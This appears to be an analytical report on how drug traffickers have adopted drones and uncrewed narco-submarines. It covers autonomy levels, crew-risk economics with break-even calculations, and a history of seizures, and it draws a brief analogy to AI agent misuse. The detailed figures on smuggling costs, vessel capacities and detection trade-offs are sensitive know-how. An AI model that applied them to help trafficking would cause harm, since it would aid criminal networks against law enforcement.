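# How criminal organizations adopt autonomous systems, and what that suggests about AI misuse

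## Smuggling, uncrewed vehicles and degrees of autonomy

For most of its history, drug smuggling has needed a person to carry the drugs or steer the vehicle. Since about 2010, smugglers have begun to do without that person on some routes. Mexican cartels started using modified commercial drones for smuggling around then, according to *Crime by Drone* (Ginn and Goodwin, 2025), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. At sea, traffickers have experimented with drug vessels that have nobody aboard, including one that Colombia's navy reported in July 2025. Such vehicles are called uncrewed, though a person may still steer them remotely.

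Traffickers' use of drones also bears on the misuse of AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent with a web browser, a command line and an email account can look up a supplier, write to it, read the reply and decide what to do next. Criminals have had access to such agents for only a short time, but traffickers have had drones for about fifteen years. This raises the questions of how quickly and how well traffickers have adopted uncrewed vehicles, and how much their experience tells us about the misuse of AI.

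### How cocaine crosses the sea

Most of the cocaine seized in the EU comes by sea, mainly in shipping containers, according to *Europe and the global cocaine trade*, an analysis by the EU's drugs agency (EUDA). Uncrewed machines compete instead with the small vessels that traffickers run themselves. Such a shipment involves building or buying the vessel, loading it, taking it across and handing over the cargo, and often no single organisation does all four. UN News' *Cocaine trafficking surges following COVID-19-related slowdown* reports that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime found an array of "service providers" who do supply-chain work for a fee.

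Building matters most for the narco-submarine, a drug vessel that runs very low in the water (most cannot fully submerge). Builders work in clandestine jungle shipyards, according to CBS News' *Drone "narco sub" — equipped with Starlink antenna — seized*, and one hull can take a year or more. Price estimates range from €600,000 in Small Wars Journal (2025) to about $2 million in Legion Magazine. *Uncrewed and Under the Radar*, a 2025 commentary by Victor González, Lenin Naranjo and Jennifer Scotland for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, gives about $1 million. Differences in vessel size probably explain some of the spread, and some of it is surely guesswork.

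The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Major Ecuador-Based Cocaine Network Linked to Violent Gangs* (August 2026) gives a detailed official account of how cocaine is loaded and carried up the Pacific coast in go-fasts, which are small, quick power boats. Fishing boats from around the Ecuadorian port of Manta load the cocaine onto the go-fasts and hide it there. Fishing boats also wait at agreed points along the route with fuel, food and medical help, and their crews watch for patrol vessels. Mexican cartels take delivery and smuggle the drugs into the United States. The accompanying chart from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC's *Ecuadorian Maritime Cocaine Trafficking Network* (2026), shows the same division of labour. The Treasury alleges that one operator coordinated 30 to 40 tons a month. The tonnage deserves more doubt than the division of labour, because a sanctions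 notice makes accusations that may not have been tested in court.

A narco-submarine's crew may be at sea for weeks. The first narco-submarine on record to bring cocaine from South America to Europe, in 2019, carried three men for 27 days in a twenty-metre fibreglass hull and burned 20,000 litres of fuel, The Rio Times reported. Crews also have to sink the vessel to destroy the evidence. When a French frigate stopped a narco-submarine in the Atlantic on 12 November 2026, three of the four people aboard jumped into the water. The fourth had already set off the scuttling mechanism. The vessel sank in less than three minutes with all but 146 kg of its cargo of several tons, according to Naval News' *French Navy Intercepts Narco Sub for First Time in Atlantic* (2026).

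Someone has to meet the vessel at the end of its crossing. In January 2026 Europol, the EU's police agency, described how a mother vessel from Latin America typically passes cocaine to a daughter vessel off West Africa. Smugglers then land it in West Africa or take it on to the Canary Islands, and they also run cocaine into mainland Spain in rigid inflatable boats, according to Shipping Telegraph's *Powerful gangs are employing new maritime cocaine trafficking methods*. Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report Highlights Shift in Maritime Cocaine Trafficking*, links the variety of methods to high production and rising consumption, which keep the market profitable enough to pay for experiments. One June, Spanish police caught a narco-submarine 200 miles from the Canary Islands, and the next day a large inflatable with four outboard motors and a radar turned up on a beach on La Palma. *Narco submarine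 stopped*, on the naval analyst H. I. Sutton's website, links the boat to the gang that was to collect the bales or possibly resupply the submarine.

Traffickers used to sink a narco-submarine after a single delivery. Wholesale cocaine prices in Europe have since halved to €15,000 a kilo, and Small Wars Journal reports that traffickers now refuel vessels at sea and send them back for another load.

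An uncrewed vehicle takes over only the crossing. People still have to build, load and meet it, and on a long route they may have to refuel it.

### The machines

Any uncrewed machine has to outperform the go-fast and the crewed narco-submarine. A go-fast is quick, but on the Pacific route it depends on the fishing boats for fuel. A narco-submarine is slow, with an 18-metre hull travelling at about 18 kilometres an hour, but its very large hold makes up for that.

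Aerial drones, or uncrewed aircraft, vary widely in size. Small ones include consumer quadcopters (the four-rotor craft that photographers use) and light fixed-wing planes. In 2015 smugglers used a small drone to carry 13 kilograms of heroin across the US-Mexico border. In 2021 Spanish authorities seized a heavy-lift drone, a larger type for bulk loads, that could bring up to 150 kilograms of drugs from Morocco. Ginn and Goodwin, who list both cases, expect criminals to use drones mainly for smuggling and surveillance, although Mexican cartels have also fitted them with weapons since 2017.

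A sea drone is an uncrewed boat or underwater craft, usually no more than eight or nine metres long. Most of what is known about how sea drones perform comes from war. Ginn and Goodwin consulted serving Ukrainian drone operators about what criminals could do with them, and the Ukrainian models they mention cost between $220,000 and $300,000 each. Uncrewed narco-submarines are a separate type, with a low hull much like that of the crewed kind and remote controls or an autopilot in place of the crew.

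The figures below for the crewed narco-submarine come mostly from Legion Magazine and Small Wars Journal, and the rest from Ginn and Goodwin.

| Machine | People aboard | Cargo | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narco-submarine | three or four | typically 3–4 tons, up to 10 tonnes | 3,200 km or more; 13,000 km for one seized vessel |
| Sea drone | none | 300–650 kg | 800–1,100 km |
| Heavy-lift aerial drone | none | up to 150 kg | Morocco to Spain |
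| Small fixed-wing aerial drone | none | about 12 kg | 40–100 km |

A smuggler would need 20 flights by the heavy-lift drone, or 250 by the small plane, to move the three tonnes that a narco-submarine typically carries. Aerial drones therefore suit land borders and narrow straits. The sea drone doesn't have the range to travel from Latin America to Europe by way of West Africa, but Ginn and Goodwin think it could make short hops in the Caribbean or the Mediterranean, or cover the last leg to shore from a mother ship. In the last case, it would replace the inflatable boat at the hand-over, and a crew would still make the ocean crossing.

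### Three degrees of autonomy

Once the crew is off the vehicle, something else has to make the decisions, and vehicles differ greatly in what that is.

A human steers a remotely piloted vehicle over a radio, cable, mobile or satellite link. In June 2022 Spanish authorities found three semi-submersibles being built near Cádiz to carry drugs across the Strait of Gibraltar. According to González, Naranjo and Scotland, an operator could have run or monitored them from anywhere with internet access. Relying on this link is a weakness because an aerial drone may crash if it loses contact with its pilot for even a few seconds, and a craft that transmits gives police a signal to look for.

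A pre-programmed vehicle follows a route that its operator sets before departure, so it needs no link to the operator and makes no decisions on the way. Ginn and Goodwin asked their Ukrainian pilots how a gang might smuggle a small load of weapons over a land border. The pilots described a pre-programmed flight at night, with the aircraft either dropping the package by parachute or landing at the other end and not returning. The plan still needed three or four people, two to send the aircraft and the others to receive it. A pre-programmed vehicle cannot cope with situations that its operator did not foresee when setting the route.

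With adaptive autonomy, the machine itself chooses how to respond to what it encounters. The clearest example in *Crime by Drone* comes from attacks rather than smuggling. Some AI-assisted attack drones have a "hunter mode" that can track licence plates and people without a pilot's guidance. A human still picks the target, and the drone controls only the pursuit. Ginn and Goodwin judge the technology costly, hard to obtain and unreliable for criminals, though less so over time. Their timeline of notable cases from 2010 to 2025 includes no trafficker's vehicle that made its own decisions.

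*What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), calls a drone "automatic" if it flies a route fixed beforehand, with a remote pilot ready to step in, and "autonomous" only if it can deal with unforeseen emergencies by itself, with the help of AI. Most other sources use "autonomous" more loosely. Ginn and Goodwin use "autonomous flight" for flying a pre-programmed route. Naval News' *Colombian Navy captures unmanned narco submarine in Caribbean Sea* calls the July 2025 vessel an "autonomous underwater vehicle" in one paragraph and describes it as designed for "remote operation" in another. Diálogo Américas' *The high tech threat* says traffickers are moving to "true autonomy". Sellers also use the word loosely, and Unmanned Aerial Online (2026) warns buyers that on a specification sheet it can mean anything from flying between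 waypoints to making decisions under unexpected pressure. When a news story calls a drug vessel "autonomous", readers can safely conclude little more than that nobody was aboard.

The same distinctions apply to software. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and acts on each answer still makes every decision, much like a remote pilot. A script that sends one message to ten thousand addresses is pre-programmed. An AI agent has adaptive autonomy because it uses the result of each step to choose the next. Adaptive autonomy is therefore the degree that matters most for AI agents, but the smuggling record has the least evidence about it.

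### Four stages of adoption

"Adopting" a machine can mean anything from building a prototype to running a fleet, so this section uses four more specific terms. The first known case is when police, a navy or a journalist first documents the machine in criminal hands. A test is a trial by a group that does not yet depend on the machine for income. Routine use is regular use in paying operations. A large share of traffic means that a substantial part of the goods moves by the new method.

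The evidence has to match the claim. One seizure is enough to establish a first case, and an unfinished or empty craft may be enough for a test. Routine use takes repeated captures with cargo aboard, or records and testimony from people inside the operation. To speak of a share one also needs an estimate of the whole trade, which is the hardest figure to get. And a machine can stop part of the way. Colombia's navy seized its first narco-submarine in 1993, and crewed ones have been in regular use for many years, yet containers still account for most of the cocaine that EU authorities seize. (Seizures are a biased guide here, since officers can search a port far more thoroughly than the open Atlantic.)

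The vessel found in July 2025 appears to have been on a test, and it would be an easy mistake to treat it as evidence of routine use. A Colombian navy spokeswoman said that it "was being tested and was empty", CBS News reported. Her statement that it was being tested matters because an empty vessel may also be heading home or going to collect a cargo. When the French navy stopped another semi-submersible on 17 November 2026, for example, it found two crew members and no drugs, according to The Straits Times' *France's navy intercepts semi-submersible suspected of drug trafficking* (2026).

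González, Naranjo and Scotland accept that reading and go further. They report that nobody had yet intercepted an uncrewed vessel of this type with drugs aboard, but because such craft are so hard to detect, they find it "plausible that they are already operating regularly". That is plausible, but the absence of loaded captures isn't evidence of regular use, because it is also what one would expect if no group had got beyond testing. There is some reason to doubt regular use. Sutton told Naval News that the uncrewed craft would be no harder to detect than its crewed equivalent, and navies do catch crewed ones carrying cocaine. If uncrewed vessels had been making paid runs in similar numbers, navies should probably have caught a loaded one. The comparison is imperfect, because navies get some of their intelligence from captured crews, and an uncrewed vessel has no crew to question.

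## What a smuggler gains by removing the crew

Police can arrest the crew of a drug vessel, and arrested people sometimes talk. Before any arrest happens, the organiser therefore has to pay sailors for the risk and limit what they know about the business. Economists worked out most of this theory in the 1980s with pilots and boat crews in mind, and it can be used to estimate what a smuggler gains by sending an uncrewed vessel.

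### Payment for risk

Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued in *Risks and Prices* (1986) that drug dealers charge for danger much as miners and deep-sea divers do. Sellers raise their prices to cover seized drugs and the risk of prison or violence. In *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, Caulkins and Reuter (2010) note that FedEx will carry a kilogram of legal goods from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, while a kilogram of cocaine leaves Colombia for under $1,500 and sells in Miami for around $15,000. They attribute almost all of that price increase to risk, since smugglers compete with one another and cannot charge a monopoly price.

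The crew, however, may receive only a small part of the markup between export and import. Reuter, Crawford and Cave (1988), in *Sealing the Borders*, a RAND study for the US Defense Department, divided a smuggler's costs into drugs, transport and personnel. They found equipment cheap next to the value of a load. A pilot who charged $250,000 to fly 250 kilograms of cocaine cost $1,000 a kilogram, or about 5% of the markup. The rest covers such things as lost cargoes, the effort of evasion and the organiser's own risk. Heroin's markup was perhaps $100,000 a kilogram, although police caught few couriers. The risk of prison therefore could not explain most of it, and the three researchers suspected that the main cause was the threat of theft by other criminals, which removing the crew does little to reduce.

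Evidence on what crews earn is poor, and the figures differ by a factor of a hundred or more. According to Associated Press' *What a Reporter Found When She Investigated US Military Strikes* (2025), most of nine men killed in the strikes on open boats leaving Venezuela were on their first or second run and earned at least $500 a trip. Newsday reported that new rules there could push a fisherman's income below $100 a month, while a drug run pays thousands at once. Narco-submarine crews seem to earn far more. A blog post by The Coconut Whisperer (2023), which is a weak source, cites a navy commander for a figure of $50,000 to $75,000 per crew member per trip. That implies a wage bill of $150,000 to $225,000 for a crew of three.

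RAND's simulation of smuggling gives a rough check on the blog's number. It assumes that a crew's pay rises with the square of the chance of capture, so an aircrew that would want $300,000 at a 25% chance would want $1.2 million at 50%. For a boat's crew of four or five at 50%, the text of *Sealing the Borders* gives $400,000, but its table of inputs gives $1.6 million. At the 23% chance of capture that the model used for sea routes, those figures imply about $85,000 or $339,000 for the whole crew, and the blog's number at least falls between them. RAND assumed the square rule rather than measuring it. If the rule is even roughly right, an uncrewed vessel is "expendable" in money terms because smugglers don't have to pay anyone more when the route gets more dangerous.

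Crews risk long prison sentences and, since September 2025, US military strikes. Reuter, Crawford and Cave estimated that a sailor on a marijuana boat bound for the United States in 1985 had an 11% chance of being arrested by the Coast Guard. They multiplied that by the chance of conviction and the average sentence to get an expected prison term of about three months per trip. In 2019 three Colombians whom the Coast Guard had caught on a semi-submersible in the Pacific were sentenced to 20, 12 and 11 years, according to DEA's *Three men sentenced to federal prison for smuggling nearly $200 million* (2019). The military strikes reportedly killed at least 64 people in the first two months, two of them on a semi-submersible.

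The theory has had a mixed record since 1986. If sellers charge for risk, more risk should mean higher prices. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller's risk of imprisonment was more than five times higher in 2005 than in 1985, yet the price had fallen to a quarter of its 1985 level. They still accept the theory as an account of the long run but call it incomplete. Pollack and Reuter reviewed the few available studies in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (2014) and concluded that prohibition itself raises prices a great deal, but they found little evidence that extra arrests or seizures raise them further. Tougher patrols alone may therefore not make crews so expensive that smugglers have to automate.

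Smugglers can also respond to danger by changing routes. *Simulation of Adaptive Response* (Crawford, Reuter and colleagues, 1988) describes the RAND simulation, in which smugglers chose among eleven routes. Raising the chance of capture to 50% on one fixed route added only 1.3% to their costs, because they moved to other routes. Costs rose by 38% when the extra danger fell on five routes at random. Using a later version, Caulkins, Crawford and Reuter (1993) add that interdiction does not cause all of a smuggler's costs and that smugglers can still fall back on moving small loads over land. Both results suggest that changing the route is often cheaper than redesigning the vessel.

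### Fear of informers

*Disorganized Crime* (1983), which Reuter published three years before *Risks and Prices*, draws on police files, confiscated records and interviews to study illegal bookmaking, lotteries and loansharking. He found that these markets were made up of small and often short-lived businesses, contrary to the popular belief that the Mafia controlled them. Informers are a large part of the explanation. Police will usually go easy on a minor figure who gives evidence against a bigger one, and everybody in the trade knows it. Employers therefore hire few people, keep them apart and tell them little. They also buy loyalty with high wages, hire relatives or frighten their staff. These precautions all cost money or keep the business small.

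A drug vessel exposes three or four such employees to capture by a navy. *Sealing the Borders* explains that organisers who never go near the drugs are fairly safe from even strict interdiction, provided that arrested crew members cannot trade information for leniency. A vessel without a crew has nobody aboard to make that trade. Diálogo Américas accordingly calls the human factor the main vulnerability of trafficking groups and the main intelligence asset of the security forces.

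How much a captured crew gives away varies, even within one well-documented case. Spanish police caught the three men who had brought a narco-submarine to Galicia in 2019. Two of them refused to name anyone else because they feared for their own lives and their families', according to VigoÉ's *El patrón del narcosubmarino alega necesidad económica*. But the pilot had used his mobile phone while on the run, which helped police arrest three other people, The Rio Times reported. H. I. Sutton also credits the crew's capture with new insight into how such vessels operate. A Venezuelan labourer on his first run, however, probably knows very little worth trading.

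An organiser also pays to control the crew. In Time's *Inside Seized Drug-Smuggling Submarines*, a former captain said an armed person was always aboard to watch the crew and the cargo, with orders to kill anyone who panicked or mutinied. If that is typical, one of the places on a narco-submarine goes to a guard who would not be needed without the rest of the crew.

Removing the crew still leaves many potential informers ashore. Mauner Mahecha was having a fleet of cocaine submarines built when an engine mechanic stopped the project, and the vessels never left shore, according to Slate's *A modern-day Fitzcarraldo of the drug world* (2013). An uncrewed vessel also needs mechanics, as well as people to install and program its controls. Juana Cabezas, a researcher in Colombia, says Mexican cartels began hiring engineers for this purpose in 2017. An engineer who has worked on several vessels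 could tell the police more than a sailor who has made one trip. So automation probably reduces the number of informers but not the damage the worst of them could do.

### What 240 kilograms are worth

The best-known estimate of the gain comes from a RUSI commentary by González, Naranjo and Scotland. They assume a crew of three weighing 80 kilograms each, so removing the crew makes room for 240 kilograms of cocaine. At a US wholesale price of $30,000 a kilogram, the extra cocaine would be worth about $7 million a trip. In Australia and New Zealand, where prices are three to six times higher, it would be worth $22 million to $43 million. The Colombian navy's research centre, CMCON, estimates that the automation equipment costs no more than $50,000.

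The $50,000 is a rough estimate. CMCON based it on the price of Tesla cars, which cost $62,000 to $76,000 including a satellite antenna, engine and bodywork, but a car does not have to run for days in salt water without a mechanic. Even at ten times the estimate, the equipment would cost $500,000, a small fraction of the $7 million.

A bigger omission is the chance of arrival. Suppose a crewed boat carries W kilograms and an otherwise identical uncrewed boat carries W + 240. Ignoring every other cost, the uncrewed boat delivers at least as much cocaine on average if its chance of arriving is at least W/(W + 240) of the crewed boat's. The price of cocaine cancels out, so the threshold is the same in Miami and Sydney. The uncrewed vessel that Colombia's navy captured in July 2025 could carry an estimated 1,500 kilograms. A crewed version would have carried 1,260, so the threshold is 84%. For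 a crewed vessel carrying 6,500 kilograms, like the one Portugal's navy stopped in April 2025, the threshold is 96%. The extra space therefore matters much less on a large boat than on a small one.

Wages and informers can go into the same calculation. Call the crew's wages L, the automation equipment A, the expected cost of a captured crew talking T, the price per kilogram v and the crewed boat's chance of arrival p. The threshold becomes

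(W − (L − A + T) / (p × v)) / (W + 240).

The table uses $30,000 for v, $50,000 for A and 80% for p, which is close to what RAND assumed for cocaine in 1988. The last row is based on a guess that in half of the failed trips, or 10% of all voyages, the crew gives information that leads the organiser to lose another shipment of the same size.

| Included in the calculation | 1,260 kg | 3,000 kg | 6,500 kg |
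|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo space only | 84.0% | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| Space, automation and three wages of $500 | 84.1% | 92.7% | 96.5% |
| Space, automation and three wages of $75,000 | 83.5% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| The same, and a captured crew that talks | 73.0% | 80.8% | 84.3% |

Wages barely change the threshold, which rises slightly because a crew at $500 a head costs less than the equipment that replaces it. The risk that a captured crew talks lowers the threshold by ten points or more, but the size of that drop depends on how often navies catch boats. If 95% of crewed boats got through instead of 80%, the last row for the small boat would be 81% instead of 73%. According to Semafor's *Drug traffickers reusing narco subs, police say*, the US government believes that the authorities stop only a tiny fraction of these vessels, which would put the real figure nearer to 81%.

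A more basic objection to the $7 million is that it counts every extra kilogram as an extra sale at the full wholesale price. That is right only if the organiser has more cocaine, and buyers for it, than the boat can carry, which seems doubtful in a glut. An organiser who wanted more room could also build a slightly larger hull. At €600,000 for three to four tonnes of capacity, room for another 240 kilograms costs roughly €36,000 to €48,000, about as much as the automation.

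If demand limits sales, the organiser cares about the cost of each kilogram delivered. With cocaine at $1,500 a kilogram in Colombia, a $1 million hull lost on every trip, and the small boat from the table, each kilogram costs $2,472 to send with a well-paid crew and $2,200 without a crew. To break even, the uncrewed boat then needs 89% of the crewed boat's chance of arrival, instead of 84%. Against a crew paid $500 each, it needs 96%. In this case the extra cargo space matters much less, and the saved wages matter much more.

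### Jobs that nobody does on an empty boat

These thresholds matter because an uncrewed vessel is likely to arrive less often than a crewed one. González, Naranjo and Scotland acknowledge that a smuggler could lose the whole cargo if the vessel breaks down at sea. The vessel from July 2025 had a camera pointed at its engine, so an operator could have watched it fail, but nobody would have been aboard to clear a fuel line.

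The longer the trip, the more it matters that nobody aboard can fix a fault. At the 18 kilometres an hour of a crewed narco-submarine, the July vessel would have needed about three and a half days to cover its maximum range of 800 nautical miles. On cargo space alone, it would break even if the chance of being stopped by a fault that a crew could have fixed was no more than about 5% a day. The 2019 crossing to Galicia took 27 days with three tonnes aboard. For a trip that long, the tolerable rate falls to about 0.3% a day, or 0.8% if one accepts the guess about crews that talk, so a diesel engine in a jungle-built hull would have to be very reliable. The space gained on such a crossing is also trivial next to the fuel. The Guardian's *Inside the narco-submarine* (2022) shows tanks for 20,000 litres, which weigh about 17 tonnes when full.

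A crew can also sink the vessel to destroy evidence. In June 2024 a crew of four scuttled their 20-metre vessel 518 kilometres west of Cádiz, and Spanish police pulled them out of the sea, according to ABC News' *Spain arrests four Colombians rescued from submarine suspected of transporting drugs*. Police had to infer from the boat and the men's behaviour that it had carried cocaine. An uncrewed boat would need a remote or automatic way to sink itself, or the navy would get the cargo, the hull and any route stored in the navigation unit. A stored route weakens the claim that an uncrewed vessel leaves no witnesses, although it reveals a place rather than a person. The organiser may also care less about destroying the evidence when there is no crew to convict.

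The hand-over is harder without a crew. A crew can wait for better weather, agree on another place or head for the beach, though it can still fail. The Galicia crew had to transfer about three tonnes of cocaine to another boat, but bad weather prevented it and they tried to scuttle their vessel, according to The War Zone's *The First Narco Submarine Ever Seized Off A European Coast* (2019). With nobody aboard, the people collecting the cargo must find a low, camouflaged hull in open water, then board and unload it without help. There is also nobody to stop a rival who finds it first, and 1,500 kilograms would be worth $45 million at the US price.

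A satellite link restores some of this judgement, because an operator ashore can change the route or the meeting point while staying far from any patrol boat. The signal may well be hard to pick up from a patrol aircraft, but Diálogo Américas overstates the case in describing control over Starlink as "undetectable". A commercial satellite service has an account, a payment and a terminal with an identity, and the company needs to know roughly where the terminal is to serve it. A captured terminal could lead the police to a buyer, much as the Galicia pilot's phone helped lead them to his associates. A vessel that follows a pre-programmed route without transmitting avoids this problem, but it cannot report a fault or change course when a frigate is waiting.

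### Which gains matter most

One percentage point of arrival chance on a 1,500-kilogram load is worth $450,000 at $30,000 a kilogram, twice the wage bill of a well-paid crew. The chance of arrival therefore matters more than the savings on wages. The most valuable feature of autonomy is radio silence, if transmitting gets vessels caught. That is uncertain, because no uncrewed vessel has a public record of voyages from which to measure the effect. The largest drawback is the lack of a mechanic, which on an ocean crossing could easily cancel all the gains.

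Cargo space and the absence of witnesses come next, and their order depends on how much the boat carries. Under the table's assumptions, space matters more than the absence of witnesses only on vessels that carry less than about 1.9 tonnes. If 95% of crewed boats get through, that threshold rises to about nine tonnes, and space matters more on nearly every real vessel. The ranking therefore depends on how often navies catch crews and how much the organiser loses when they do, both of which are poorly known.

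Saving wages ranks low among the gains as long as the organiser can sell everything that arrives, and higher if buyers are scarce. Expendability also saves wages, which are higher on more dangerous routes. If navies caught half of all crews, and crews then demanded RAND's larger figure of $1.6 million, the small boat's threshold would fall from 84% to 77%. Distance from the operator probably ranks last, because the organiser already stays ashore. It protects the person who steers, but it requires a link that radio silence rules out.

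Smugglers can also save money without removing the crew, by refuelling narco-submarines at sea for another trip. Spanish authorities say that networks can no longer afford to sink their boats, according to The Olive Press (2025). Cost cannot be the only reason, because a €600,000 hull is worth 40 kilograms of cocaine at €15,000 a kilogram, and a load is three tonnes or more. The year that a hull can take to build may matter as much as its price. Still, in the cost-per-kilogram example, a crewed boat that makes two deliveries sends cocaine for $2,075 a kilogram, compared with $2,200 for an uncrewed boat that makes one. The difference is about $157,000 per delivery, which would have to cover the refuelling and the voyage home.

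An uncrewed boat could in principle make several trips too, but somebody would have to meet it in mid-ocean to refuel it and check the engine. Uncrewed boats look most attractive where the crossing is short and the hull is cheap enough to abandon. González, Naranjo and Scotland report that 3D printing and lighter materials can cut the cost of a hull to $50,000 or $100,000. At those prices, automation would raise the total cost by 50 to 100 percent.

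## Uncrewed drug vessels seized since 1988

Police and navies have found about half a dozen reasonably well-attested uncrewed drug vessels in 37 years. Most were small craft for narrow seas, as the economics favours cheap, short-range boats. But the best-known one, which Colombia's navy seized off Tayrona National Park in 2025, was meant for the open Caribbean. Only one had a documented load of cocaine, and a fishing boat was towing that vessel.

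### Craft towed behind a boat

Lists of uncrewed drug vessels usually start with a craft built to be towed, which was found off Boca Raton, Florida, in 1988. There is little public information about it, and its payload and owner are unclear. A towed craft has nobody aboard, but it needs no guidance system because the crew of the towing boat steers it. *Narco-Submarines*, a 2014 study for the US Army by Ramirez and Bunker, calls such craft "narco torpedoes" and counts them as one of three main types of narco-submarine. It also describes a simpler device, a container that divers attach to the bottom of a cargo ship with bolts or magnets. One found in Rotterdam in April 2013 held 101 kg of cocaine.

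A towed craft found in August 2005 is much better documented. A US Coast Guard team saw a fishing boat, the Rio Mar I, trailing a cable south-west of the Galápagos Islands, and photographed the towing harness. By the time they stopped the boat on 19 August, the harness was gone. The next day, according to *Submarine Used To Transport Cocaine* (Silvestrini, 2006), they found a 31-foot steel submersible about 15 miles away, carrying 5,500 pounds (2.5 tonnes) of cocaine. It still had 350 feet of cable attached and had an electronic transmitter in its nose, presumably so the smugglers could find it again.

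Prosecutors said the captain had admitted in jail that the crew released the cable when a helicopter flew over and a radar contact came towards them. Towing therefore let the crew drop the evidence without sinking it, but the photographs still tied the cargo to the boat. Leaving the cargo vessel uncrewed did not protect the smugglers, because they were on the boat towing it, and all eight Colombian fishermen aboard pleaded guilty.

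### Small craft with their own engines

An uncrewed vessel has to follow a set route or receive commands from elsewhere. On 27 November 2014, Colombia's navy found the earliest uncrewed prototype on CMCON's list at an abandoned camp in the Santa Bárbara estuary in Chocó, on the Pacific coast. According to the RUSI commentary, its builders meant to attach it to another vessel near the shore and then release it to navigate by itself, which suggests a pre-programmed route. The commentary names no suspects.

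The next case came from Spain, where police arrested eight people over a workshop in Castellar de la Frontera, near Gibraltar. In April 2021, French police had tipped off Spanish police about an organisation there that supplied French gangs with modified vehicles and gadgets. A father and son had the technical knowledge, according to La Prensa Latina's *Police break up drug ring using aerial, underwater drones to smuggle cargo*. Police said the gang trafficked drugs on a medium scale and also built craft for other traffickers, according to DIARIO Bahía de Cádiz's *Cae en Castellar una trama que fabricaba para otros narcotraficantes drones submarinos*.

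Police called the craft underwater drones, but Al Navío's *Drones y sumergibles los narcotraficantes mejoran sus medios* describes something like a surfboard that travels on the surface, with a tank underneath for 150 to 200 kg. One was finished and two were still under construction, all for a French organisation that wanted to move cocaine. They had GPS navigation, and an operator could steer or monitor them over the internet. The 30 km range that Al Navío reports is for six large aerial drones from the same workshop. The best available figure for the vessels is RUSI's maximum of 50 km for all uncrewed models before 2025, which is more than enough to cross the Strait of Gibraltar, about 14 km wide at its narrowest.

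The RUSI commentary dates this find to 4 June 2022, but it probably has the wrong month. The Local's *Spain seizes first underwater drug smuggling drones* (2022) shows that the police announced the find on 4 July.

In May 2024 Italian police announced that they had seized a small remote-controlled submarine, probably intended for an international trafficking network, CBS News reported. CBS News did not give the submarine's range or payload.

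None of these three finds included a vessel caught with drugs aboard. However, Naval News, drawing on H. I. Sutton, reports that authorities had earlier detected small uncrewed craft carrying cannabis from Albania to Italy and from Morocco to Spain. It gives no dates or quantities. If the report is right, RUSI's statement that nobody had intercepted such a vessel with drugs aboard can be true only of larger ones.

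Captain Glehiston Hernández Gutiérrez, the head of CMCON, told Saffon (2024), in *Latin American drug traffickers are using more sophisticated methods*, that the centre was detecting more and more uncrewed vessels, which traffickers used together with fishing boats or speedboats on parts of a route. He said that cases often went unrecorded because the loads were small, and that the reports that were made did not reach the media. This is hard to reconcile with CMCON's list, which had only two entries before 2025, from Chocó and Cádiz. Perhaps the list covers only purpose-built craft that can navigate alone, and Hernández was also counting simpler devices. He had access to official reports, and his claim is the best evidence that some groups had gone beyond testing on short stretches by 2024.

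### The vessel off Tayrona

Admiral Juan Ricardo Rozo announced the Tayrona seizure on 2 July 2025. CMCON estimated that the vessel could carry 1,500 kg for 500 to 800 nautical miles (930 to 1,480 km), enough to reach the far coasts of Central America. Some accounts omit the word "nautical", and *The Subaquatic Frontier of Drug Trafficking* (2025), an article in Small Wars Journal, gives the range as 800 to 1,280 km, which matches a conversion from ordinary miles.

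Neither figure comes from a known voyage. The vessel had no drugs aboard, and public accounts don't mention whether it carried ballast instead. An empty hull rides higher in the water than a full one and burns fuel at a different rate, so the builders would have learned little from a run without ballast about how the vessel behaves with a tonne and a half of cocaine.

The navy announced the seizure on 2 July but probably made it some weeks or months earlier. RUSI gives 2 July as the day of capture, while The Maritime Executive's *Colombian Navy Captures Unmanned Narco-Sub with Starlink Connection* (2025) reports that the navy found the vessel in April. The Washington Times (2025) noted that officials did not say when they had taken it. April seems more likely because Rozo was presenting the results of a multinational operation and seizure figures for the first half of the year, which would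 be an occasion to report earlier finds. RUSI could easily have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of capture, and its date for the Spanish case is also doubtful. The Maritime Executive misdates the announcement to 3 July.

Accounts also differ on how the vessel navigated. AFP's *Colombia seizes drone narco-submarine for first time* (2025) quoted the navy as referring to "automated navigational technology", while other reports emphasised remote control over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The vessel's equipment could support either. It had a GPS device, which is enough to follow a pre-programmed route. It also had two Starlink antennas and two cameras, one on the bow facing ahead and one inside to monitor the engine. A bow camera is of little use unless someone is watching the video, and Sutton told Naval News that a high-capacity, two-way satellite link would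 be key to making such vessels viable. The most likely arrangement is an autopilot that holds a course while an operator ashore watches and takes over when necessary.

No public account describes software that could recognise a patrol boat or plan a way around it, so Rozo's term "partial autonomy" fits better than Diálogo Américas' "true autonomy". On this report's scale, the vessel was both pre-programmed and remotely piloted, and nothing shows that it had adaptive autonomy.

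The navy said that the vessel belonged to the Gulf Clan, Colombia's largest trafficking group, but seems not to have explained how it knew, with no crew to question. The Clan may not have built it. Diálogo Américas reports that the Clan controls territory and supplies cocaine while foreign partners supply the technology. If so, the Clan's ownership of the vessel is weak evidence of who could build another.

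Naval News called the seizure the first known use of uncrewed underwater vessels in drug trafficking, and AFP called it the first reported discovery of a drone narco-submarine in South American waters. The finds in the Pacific in 2005 and in Chocó in 2014 count against both claims. The evidence better supports RUSI's narrower claim that this was the largest and most advanced vessel of its kind and the first that a navy had captured at sea.

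### Reported cases that had crews

No report in English or Spanish published by early December 2026 seems to describe a second vessel like the one off Tayrona. Colombia's navy counted seven more semi-submersibles in the region between July and the first week of December 2025, but Diálogo Américas still called the Tayrona case unprecedented for the country.

Colombian forces seized a similar boat in July 2026, but there is no reason to count it as uncrewed. They found the 52-foot low-profile boat and two Starlink antennas in a raid on a logistics site at Uribia, in the far north of the country. Comando General de las Fuerzas Militares de Colombia's *Colombian Navy and Colombian Aerospace Force hit drug trafficking networks* lists the antennas with radios, phones and ballistic vests, as equipment for the network's communications, and lists nothing that points to an autopilot or remote steering.

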